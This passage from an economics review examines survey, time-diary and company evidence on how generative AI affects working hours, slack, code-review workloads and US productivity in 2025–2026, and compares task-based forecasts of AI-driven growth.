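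Experiments have usually found gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard explain that those experiments covered jobs that suit chatbots unusually well, such as customer support, and tasks where people could use them continuously. Self-reported time savings could also be too high or too low, and one study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant found that users overstated the time they saved.

For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers. About 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and these users said it had reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%. Averaged over the whole workforce, the reduction is 1.4%. About half of users had saved almost nothing, while some had saved more than 20%. A single task typically accounted for around 70% of a user's savings. Suh and Oh report that, among users, professional occupations had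 the highest average savings, at 2.8%. The average for all users cannot exceed the highest group average, so the figures for occupations probably include people who did not use AI.

*AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann, Dias Da Silva and Lebastard, 2026), a study by economists at the European Central Bank, found larger savings in a survey of consumers in 11 countries. According to the Cyprus Mail, the median user saved three hours a week, and 52% of workers used AI on the job, up from 26% two years earlier. People who used it to write or correct code saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers did so. The economists calculated the 3.8% saving for the whole workforce by applying the median saving to the 48.8% of workers who used AI and saved time. The average saving was probably higher than the median because a few people reported very large savings.

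We can't read the 2.8% and 7.7% figures as a trend, because the surveys covered different countries and occupations and asked different questions. The increase is still consistent with the rapid improvement of AI tools between 2024 and 2026.

### Did the saved time become slack?

Suh and Oh asked generative AI users how their weekly hours on each task had changed and how much they now produced, on a scale where 100 meant their output before they used the technology. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, which means there was almost no linear relationship. They inferred that workers had taken most of the saved time as leisure on the job.

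Errors in people's answers could hide a real relationship. If random errors make up half of the variation in both answers, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. But the errors would have to be very large to hide a strong relationship in the Korean data. Suh and Oh estimated that saving an extra 1% of working time was associated with no change in output, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3% to 0.3%. If people had used all the saved time to produce more, their output should have risen by about 1%. Random errors in reported time savings shrink such an estimate in proportion to their share of the variation in those reports, so they would have to make up about two-thirds of that variation to hide an effect of that size.

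More seriously, the survey may have missed time that people put back into the same task. Suppose two clerks each spend 10 hours a week writing letters, and AI doubles their speed. One keeps writing for 10 hours and reports no time saved and doubled output. The other writes the same number of letters as before in 5 hours, and reports a 50% time saving and no change in output. Among workers like these, larger time savings go with smaller gains in output. Workers who find AI of little use report small changes in both, which pushes the correlation in the opposite direction. The two patterns could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, even if many people were producing more.

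Surprisingly, more than a third of users reported that their output had fallen, and 40% of this group said they were not yet used to the tools. Others may have misunderstood a question about their "individual output volume" and reported only the work they still did without AI.

Suh and Oh also estimated slack directly, by asking people how many of their hours at work they actually spent working. AI increased the share of time at work that users spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points. Users had saved 3.8% of their active working time, so the extra slack probably accounts for less than half of the time saved. Among people whose output had changed by the same amount, those who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction. Extra slack could explain this, but so could relief that AI had taken over tedious work.

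In Denmark, by contrast, 85% of users said they moved saved time to other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks or leisure. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reported these figures in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a later version of their study. People could choose more than one answer, and some may not have wanted to admit to taking breaks. Even so, the answers make it unlikely that slack absorbed most of the saved time in Denmark.

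*AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer, 2026) analysed further answers to the ECB survey. In June 2026, 56% of people in the euro area who used AI at work said they completed more work, and 47% said its quality had improved, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. These percentages don't measure the size of the gains, so the average gain could still be small. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) also found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI.

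### Checking and other new work

Euro-area users who did not complete more work most often blamed the time they needed to check and correct what the AI produced. A survey that measures only how much faster people write or code will miss that extra time.

Some Danish workers said chatbots had given them extra work, including 12% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote the tools. Of the new AI-related tasks workers described, about 42% involved producing material with AI, such as marketing copy. Reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and legal compliance made up 35%, and about 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace. This last kind of work is a complementary investment, like the redesign of procedures that accompanied earlier computers. If it is temporary, some of the time it takes will later be free for other uses.

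AI can also save one person time while creating work for someone else. About 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of the technology, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Email similarly let senders give their colleagues more to read. An estimate based only on users would include the time AI saved them but omit the extra work it created for non-users.

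### Working hours in Denmark

Few Danish workers seem to have used AI to go home earlier. Humlum and Vestergaard matched their survey to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, hours changed by nearly the same amount for users and similar non-users, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or whose employers encouraged their use.

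The records do not show breaks at work or unrecorded evening work, so actual hours could have changed without affecting the result. The method also identifies only differences between users and non-users, so it would miss a change that affected both groups equally.

Pay did not rise either, which helps explain why hours stayed the same. Users who wanted more free time had almost no extra income to help them afford shorter hours. In the 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains were passed on as higher pay. At 5%, a productivity gain of 2.8% would raise pay by 0.14%. If hours fall by 0.2% for each 1% rise in pay, as Boppart and Krusell estimated for the long run, that would shorten the working week by less than a minute.

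### Longer hours in exposed occupations

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI and the Extended Workday* that Americans in occupations exposed to AI were working longer. They used time diaries from the American Time Use Survey for 2004 to 2023, with a main sample of 124,385 people outside the technology industry. They measured exposure by using language models to compare descriptions of each occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents.

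After ChatGPT appeared, working in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI, rather than the 25th, was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. People in more exposed occupations also had less leisure, especially for relaxing, socialising and travelling. The increase in work was larger where AI complemented people's work instead of replacing it, and in regions where people searched for AI more often on Google. Over the whole period from 2004, the same difference in exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. That figure fell by about half when Jiang and colleagues compared people within the same occupation.

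They explain the longer hours with a model of an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works. Pay consists of a fixed amount plus a share β of measured output. In a standard version of the model, the employer's best choice is

β = p² / (p² + rcσ²)

and the employee's effort is βp/c. Here p is how much a unit of effort adds to output, c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, r is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the random variation in measured output. If output depends heavily on luck, linking pay to it exposes the employee to a lot of risk, so the employer keeps the link weak.

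In this model, AI can increase working hours by raising p, because an extra hour of work then pays more (the substitution effect). Consistent with this explanation, Jiang and colleagues found that both wages and hours were higher in occupations more exposed to AI.

If AI monitoring can track and evaluate work more accurately, it lowers σ², so employers can better tell effort from luck and tie pay more closely to effort. When p, c, r and σ² all equal 1, β and effort are both a half. If better monitoring halves σ², both rise to two-thirds, and the employee works a third harder even though the technology has not made her any more productive.

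Hours also depend on who receives the gains. Higher pay can lead workers to choose more leisure, but this effect is weak if employers keep the gains or competition passes them to customers through lower prices. The increase in hours was largest where workers had few alternative employers and where firms faced strong competition for customers. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI were also less satisfied with their work–life balance.

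To test the monitoring explanation, Jiang and colleagues examined the shift to remote work in 2020, when many employers adopted AI surveillance. Among people whose jobs could be done from home, hours rose more in occupations that were more exposed to monitoring technology. This pattern did not appear among self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, which makes it less likely that some other feature of these occupations caused the increase. However, some self-employed people may already have worked from home, so the shift would have changed less for them. Hours at HCL also rose after staff went home, even though software had already been recording their activity. The test concerns monitoring in 2020 and does not show that ChatGPT made employees work longer than self-employed people.

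The 3.75-hour increase is hard to attribute to people using ChatGPT. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone there used it. In late 2023, about 40% of workers in the exposed occupations Humlum and Vestergaard studied had ever used ChatGPT for work. Even if greater exposure raised use by 40 percentage points in the United States, and ChatGPT affected only its users, each additional user would have had to work about nine hours longer to raise the average by 3.75. The Danish results rule out an increase of even one recorded hour in a 37-hour week.

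Unrecorded work, such as work done in the evening, could explain some of the difference, since people can include it in a time diary. Employers might also have raised their expectations of everyone in exposed occupations, whether or not they used AI. But some of the increase may have had nothing to do with AI. The sample included unemployed people, classified by their last job, so average hours could rise because more people found work. The survey sample changes each year, and the data covered little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations were mostly office jobs, and the end of pandemic conditions may have affected hours in those jobs differently than in others.

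### Taking on more work

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, observed how AI changed daily work at a 200-person American technology company. Ye spent eight months visiting the company, attended its meetings and did more than 40 interviews. Employees had broad access to generative AI and often took on extra work without being asked.

Ye told Laura Counts that work had intensified in three ways. People did tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They filled natural pauses in the day by sending prompts to AI systems at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several jobs going at once, for example by running AI agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

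Employees described excitement and momentum while using the tools, but looking back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye warned that colleagues and managers could come to expect the extra output, which would put pressure on people to do still more. BlackBerry users had described a similar spiral of expectations about how quickly they should reply.

The research is still in progress and has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a busy year or a growing company. Ye and Ranganathan also did not report how many hours the changes added. Their observations explain how a tool that speeds up individual tasks could leave people with more to do, but they don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

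### Software and the limits of human review

Software companies record in detail who wrote and reviewed each piece of code, which makes the effects of faster work easier to follow. Developers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

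The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Researchers compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and was higher with heavier use. By April 2026, the main estimate of the combined gain was 46%, although other methods gave smaller figures. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time. It may also have come from AI, for example through better models, but the comparison cannot show whether it did.

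A developer could meet such a target without producing more by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. That does not seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines of code to 61. Longer hours explain only a small part of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase in output, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. They produced much more code and worked slightly longer, with no sign that the time saved became leisure.

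Reviewers could not keep up, because the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. Human review had become a weak link, meaning a slow task that limits total output however fast the other tasks become.

Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two hours to review. A team that spends 80 hours on these tasks can complete 10 changes. If AI doubles the speed of writing, each change takes five hours instead of eight, and the team can complete 16. But it must then spend 32 hours on review instead of 20. If reviewers still have only 20 hours, the team can still complete only 10 changes, unless it reviews them less thoroughly or finds another way to check them.

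The company mostly turned to automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures could miss faults that appear later or code that is hard to maintain. If so, the company would later spend some of the time it saved on review repairing code.

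The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI. It did not limit spending on the tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of how useful the software was to customers.

### Targets and free time

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because time saved on a task, total hours and output are different things. Danish users could save an hour a week on some tasks, spend it on others and leave work at the usual time. Developers at the software company produced about twice as many pull requests while working slightly more days. The Danish records and the American diaries do conflict on total hours, and the Danish records are stronger evidence of the effect of using AI because they identify who used it.

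Employers' targets may explain part of the remaining variation. Suh and Oh suggest that many Korean employees have fixed quotas and can relax once they meet them. The software company doubled its target, so developers had a reason to spend the time they saved on writing more code. When remote work slowed HCL's employees down, the company kept its goals fixed, and employees worked longer to meet them. If AI speeds people up under fixed goals, they can work less, but they may still have to stay at their desks. The companies in the four-day-week trials aimed for the same output and gave employees the time off.

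## AI and the US productivity figures of 2025 and 2026

If workers use some of the time that AI saves to produce more, output per hour should rise in the national figures. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous decade, and in the third quarter of 2026 it grew at its fastest rate in six years. Economists disagree about how much of this growth comes from AI.

### The figures of 8 December 2026

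In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported these growth rates for private businesses outside farming, in percent a year:

| Period | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Productivity grew 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and has averaged 2.2% since 1947. If growth had stayed at 1.5% after 2019, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. The recent pace is clearly faster than that of the 2010s, but close to the long-run average and well below the 3.3% of 1997 to 2005.

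The third-quarter figure is weak evidence by itself. A 4.9% annual rate means output per hour rose about 1.2% in three months, so any error in the quarterly growth figure becomes about four times as large in the annual rate. BLS first estimated the rate at 3.6% and raised it after government statisticians revised GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, as Mutikani (2026) reported. BLS also raised its estimate of growth over the year from 2.1%, published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%.

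Productivity grew at a 2.1% rate in the second quarter. Together with the annual figure, this implies average growth of only about 1.3% in the previous two quarters. Productivity last grew faster than 4.9% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns.

Output grew no faster over the past year than it has on average since 2019. Productivity growth was slightly above average because hours barely increased. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter. They may have needed fewer people because of AI, or they may have put off hiring and asked existing staff to do more, and either would raise output per hour.

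The labour share, the part of business output that workers receive as pay and benefits, fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose 0.7% more than consumer prices over the year, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7%. AI could produce this pattern by replacing workers, but the record low is weak evidence that it has, because the labour share was already falling after 2004.

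### Building AI and using it

Spending on data centres and chips can raise GDP before AI has helped anyone work faster. If a company spends $70 million on imported servers and $30 million on American construction to build a data centre, GDP rises by only $30 million, because statisticians subtract imports. Hours worked also rise, so output per hour changes little unless building data centres produces more per hour than other work. The larger effect on productivity comes later, if the company's customers use the servers to produce more.

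Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimated that software, data centres and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026. But in quarters when imports jumped, they offset much of this investment. In November 2026, Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said the AI building boom was adding to demand and inflation, while the productivity gains would come "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

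Strong demand can also raise measured productivity for a while without any new technology. When orders pick up, a factory runs its machines longer and its staff spend less time waiting, so each paid hour yields more. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to increased investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. The gain from heavier use would probably disappear in a slump, though the added equipment would remain.

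### Brynjolfsson's claim that the payoff has begun

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the productivity J-curve, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the gains from AI were finally visible. He estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the past decade. In his view, the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", in which that investment pays off.

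Brynjolfsson's evidence was that output had stayed strong while employment had hardly grown. Fortune (2026) reported that BLS had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and that forecasters expected GDP growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter. Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*, quotes Brynjolfsson calling this "decoupling" of output from employment the hallmark of productivity growth.

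The revision to jobs raises productivity growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the 403,000 jobs it removed were about 0.25% of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls. Later data have also weakened the case for a take-off at the end of 2025, since productivity growth averaged only about 1.3% over the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The 2.7% rate was not new either, since the Labor Department had reported the same rate for 2024, according to Marketplace (2025).

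Two strong years in a row make it less likely that 2025 was a fluke. Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, a sceptic about computers, on how fast productivity will grow this decade. Fast growth could win Brynjolfsson the bet, but it would not show that AI was the cause.

### The case for a small effect so far

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a different conclusion from Brynjolfsson in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judged that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflected factors that predated generative AI. They found that AI use was growing rapidly, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. Its effects on employment also appeared small, and were clearest among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

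The timing supports those who doubt that AI caused the faster productivity growth of the current business cycle. That growth began in late 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Davis calculated in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity* that productivity had grown 2.4% a year since the beginning of 2024. If that rate held until the third quarter of 2026, growth from late 2019 to the end of 2023 must have averaged about 2.2%. Only 5% of American businesses told the Census Bureau in February 2024 that they used AI, compared with 18% in December 2025. Productivity therefore grew almost as fast before 2024, when few businesses used AI, as it has since.

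A defender of AI could reply that the pandemic distorted the earlier years. The shift to remote work might have brought a one-off gain in some industries, and AI might have sustained growth after that gain ran out. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that productivity grew about 2.5% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s. That period begins around the time of ChatGPT's release, but AI could hardly have caused much of the first year's growth, because so few firms used it then.

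Carollo and colleagues published their paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so the paper does not cover the strong third quarter. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, but they disagree with Brynjolfsson about whether those effects have arrived.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) looks for an effect in surveys of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys, which made executives more willing to take part. The organisers of the American and British surveys recruited executives by telephone and did not pay them, which reduces the risk of impostors answering for money, a common problem in online surveys of professionals.

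Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. About half of the 1.4% gain would come from higher output and half from employing fewer people. However, 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity.

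A gain of 0.29% over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year. American productivity has grown 0.8 points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle, so on the executives' figures AI would account for about an eighth of the improvement.

The survey measures small effects crudely. Executives chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. An executive who thought AI had raised productivity by 0.5% had to choose between "no impact", which counted as zero, and an answer that counted as five times that gain. Executives' forecasts of their own sales have been fairly accurate in the past, but it is harder to know how much of a firm's growth is due to one technology.

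American executives in a later survey were more positive about the results so far, but they may have overestimated them. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that the executives reported productivity gains from AI, but that the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

Large productivity gains in particular tasks can have little effect on national productivity. In March 2026 the bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). If AI makes people 30% faster at tasks that take up 2% of working time, it saves only about 0.5% of all working hours.

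### Gains in AI-heavy industries

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most. Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, examined the three sectors whose tasks AI can do best: information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. Their productivity has grown 3.7% a year since early 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy. They account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of the national productivity gain. Growth in the other sectors has been slowing since 2023, so AI's contribution may be growing even though the national average has been steady.

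The Kansas City Fed compared industries by the share of firms using AI. Productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster where that share was 10 points higher. But AI use explained less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry added to the national pickup. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although a smaller share of manufacturers used AI. Industries that produced nearly two-thirds of the economy's output contributed nothing, on balance, to the pickup.

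The Kansas City data end in mid-2025. Over the following year, output per worker rose 13.7% in the information sector and 2.2% across the economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the St. Louis figures imply that it produces about 7% of inflation-adjusted output. Its productivity growth was 6 percentage points above its average since 2010, enough to add roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

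The information sector's productivity figures are some of the strongest evidence for an effect of AI, but they don't show that AI is making ordinary office work more productive. The sector includes software publishers and data centres, which sell AI services as well as using them. A data centre filled with new servers can sell far more computing without hiring many people. In the late 1990s, too, the clearest gains were at the firms that made computers.

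Information and communications technology firms had also overhired during the pandemic and later cut staff. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics acknowledged this but still thought AI was making a large contribution, because, as Fortune reported, the job cuts continued even after output boomed.

Davis also compared the United States with the European Union, where people use AI less. Across the EU, sectors more exposed to AI had not raised productivity faster than others. Exposed sectors did better in the European countries that used more AI, and the United States fitted the same pattern. However, Davis measured each country's AI use only by its use of Anthropic's Claude. A country with a thriving software industry would probably use Claude heavily and have fast productivity growth in its exposed sectors even if Claude had no effect. Davis noted that the comparison shows only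 a correlation.

### Patterns that would identify an AI effect

Economists can separate the possible causes of the pickup by looking at where and when productivity grows.

| Cause | Industries with the largest gains | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Those that use it most, compared with their own past growth | Begins after adoption and lasts through a slump |
| Building AI | Construction, computer equipment and data centres | Follows spending on AI |
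| Business cycle | Those with the strongest demand | Reverses when demand weakens |
| Weak hiring | Those that left jobs unfilled, whether or not they use AI | Fades when hiring recovers |
| Errors in the data | No consistent pattern | Shrinks as statisticians revise output and hours |

The comparison with past growth matters because industries that use a lot of AI were often growing quickly before they adopted it. Suppose annual productivity growth rises from 3% to 4% in heavy users of AI after adoption, and from 1% to 1.5% in light users over the same period. The gap is then 2.5 points, but 2 points of it existed before adoption, so only the remaining half-point could be an effect of AI.

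By this test the evidence is mixed. The information sector's lead over the whole economy grew from an average of about 6.5 points since 2010 to 11.5 points in the year to mid-2026. Soto and colleagues regard a widening gap between sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI as a possible early sign of its effect, but they found that productivity trends in all three groups had stayed fairly consistent. Their high-exposure group contained much the same sectors as Davis's, so his 3.7% may partly reflect a difference that already existed.

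The result can also depend on when economists assume that AI became widespread. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* uses data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP. In the paper's main model, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about timing.

If firms were hiring little because they couldn't find staff, they would probably be bidding up wages. Real hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the past year, which suggests that they wanted few extra workers. Either AI or ordinary caution about hiring could explain that, and researchers could test which by comparing firms in the same industry. If AI is the cause, the firms that use it most should have raised output per hour more than their competitors, and should keep that advantage when hiring recovers.

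Revisions could still raise or lower the productivity figures for 2025 and 2026, as they did for the revival of the 1990s. The official accounts of total factor productivity (TFP) by industry, which BEA produces with BLS, run only to 2024 (BEA 2026), so they do not yet cover the two disputed years.

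## Forecasts of AI-driven growth and what they imply for working time

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Economists disagree about how many tasks AI can do, how soon firms will use it, and how much the tasks still left to people will limit output. Computers raised the same questions. The answers also matter for working time, because people have usually taken part of a rise in pay as shorter hours.

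### Four numbers behind a forecast

One common method estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed share × adopted share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up. The adopted share is the fraction of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost. The cost saving is the average reduction in labour costs where firms use AI, and multiplying it by the labour share gives the reduction in total costs. If AI cuts labour costs by 40% in a business that spends half its money on labour, total costs fall by 20%.

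Daron Acemoglu used this formula in 2024, as did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The table gives their inputs, as listed in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Adopted share of exposed tasks | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
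| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The tenfold difference comes from more than one input. Acemoglu would have estimated a gain of 2.0% if he had used Aghion and Bunel's exposed share and kept his own figures for everything else, and 4.3% if he had also used their adopted share.

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's contribution to TFP growth comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year, less than a typical revision to the official data. Aghion and Bunel's comes to 0.68 points, about two-thirds of the increase in TFP growth during the computer boom of 1997 to 2005.

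Acemoglu took his exposed share from existing estimates of which tasks AI could affect. He then argued that even 0.66% might be too high, because the early evidence on AI came from easy tasks. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success. Hard tasks, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough, depend on context, and it may take a long time to learn whether someone did them well. He expects AI to help less with hard tasks, so he lowered his estimate to about 0.53%. Anton Korinek, an economist who has published much higher forecasts, regards difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep progressing to harder tasks.

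Earlier computers could not draft a contract or discuss a diagnosis, so experience with them is little help in estimating the share of tasks exposed to AI. It is more useful for estimating adoption and cost savings. Large firms took five to seven years to get the most from their computers, which is a reason to doubt that they will use AI for half of all suitable tasks within a few years. Forecasters should also subtract from the savings the cost of the time people spend checking the results, which short trials can miss.

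The formula gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity, not permanently faster growth. It leaves out new products, faster research and the extra capital that firms buy when AI makes investment more profitable. It is accurate only for small changes, because it adds up the savings on each task as if tasks did not depend on one another.

### How the remaining tasks limit output

A free medical diagnosis cures no one if the hospital has no nurse to give the treatment. Nursing is then a weak link, like human review at the software company that doubled its output of code. How much a weak link limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is the percentage change in the relative quantities of two tasks used when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like one driver for each bus.

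Suppose labour is the only input and tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free. If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | No substitution (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
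| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If tasks that account for 20% of costs become free, the fifth of the workforce that did them can move to the remaining tasks, giving each 25% more labour. Output rises by 25% if the free tasks cannot substitute for the others. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, people can also use more of the free tasks to save on the costly ones, which multiplies output by 1.25 again, for a total gain of 56%. Because these tasks are already free, making computing another million times cheaper would not increase either gain.

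In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) made a more cautious calculation, which holds the output of the remaining tasks constant. If tasks that account for 20% of costs became free, output would rise by 25% at an elasticity of 0.5 and would not rise at all at an elasticity of zero. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive AI that did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20%. That is probably too low, because displaced office workers would eventually do other work. If they could all move at once to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%.

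The share of income going to computers is evidence that the elasticity is below one. If people could easily use a cheap input in place of expensive ones, they would spend a larger share of their money on it as its price fell. Information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it later fell to 3.0% even though computing kept getting cheaper. These figures predate most of the recent spending on AI.

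If every task that information technology performed in 2000 had become free, the formula implies that output would have risen by only 4 to 9%. This helps explain why someone at an ordinary desk is not 100 million times more productive, even though the desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), draws this contrast.

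Jones and Tonetti argue that giving machines more tasks produced larger gains than improving them at the tasks they already did. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction machines performed in each decade. For private business as a whole, ChatGPT's estimate rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculated that the country would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950.

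The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the calculation no longer shows that they improved much faster than people did, because their minimum lead in annual productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The evidence for weak links is stronger because it also includes many separate studies of how easily firms can substitute machines for workers.

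### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, combined the task-based formula with weak links and a labour market in which displaced workers need time to find jobs. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the study in September. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff), which employ 62% of American workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

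| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above its no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above its no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
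| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms add capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would have been. Capital receives at least 40% of income, so the extra capital adds more than 5 percentage points to GDP growth, on top of the 3.1% gain from TFP.

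Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. Their inputs for mid-2026 imply that AI was then involved in about 1.4% of the work in the economy. That share would have to nearly triple in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario and rise about twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

Some of the model's omissions make its growth figures too low. It leaves out robots. AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which increases research budgets. The new ideas do not help AI take over more tasks. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Other omissions make the scenarios look too smooth. For example, unemployed people do not cut their spending enough to cause a recession, and a displaced programmer who finds work as an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

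### What economists and forecasters expect

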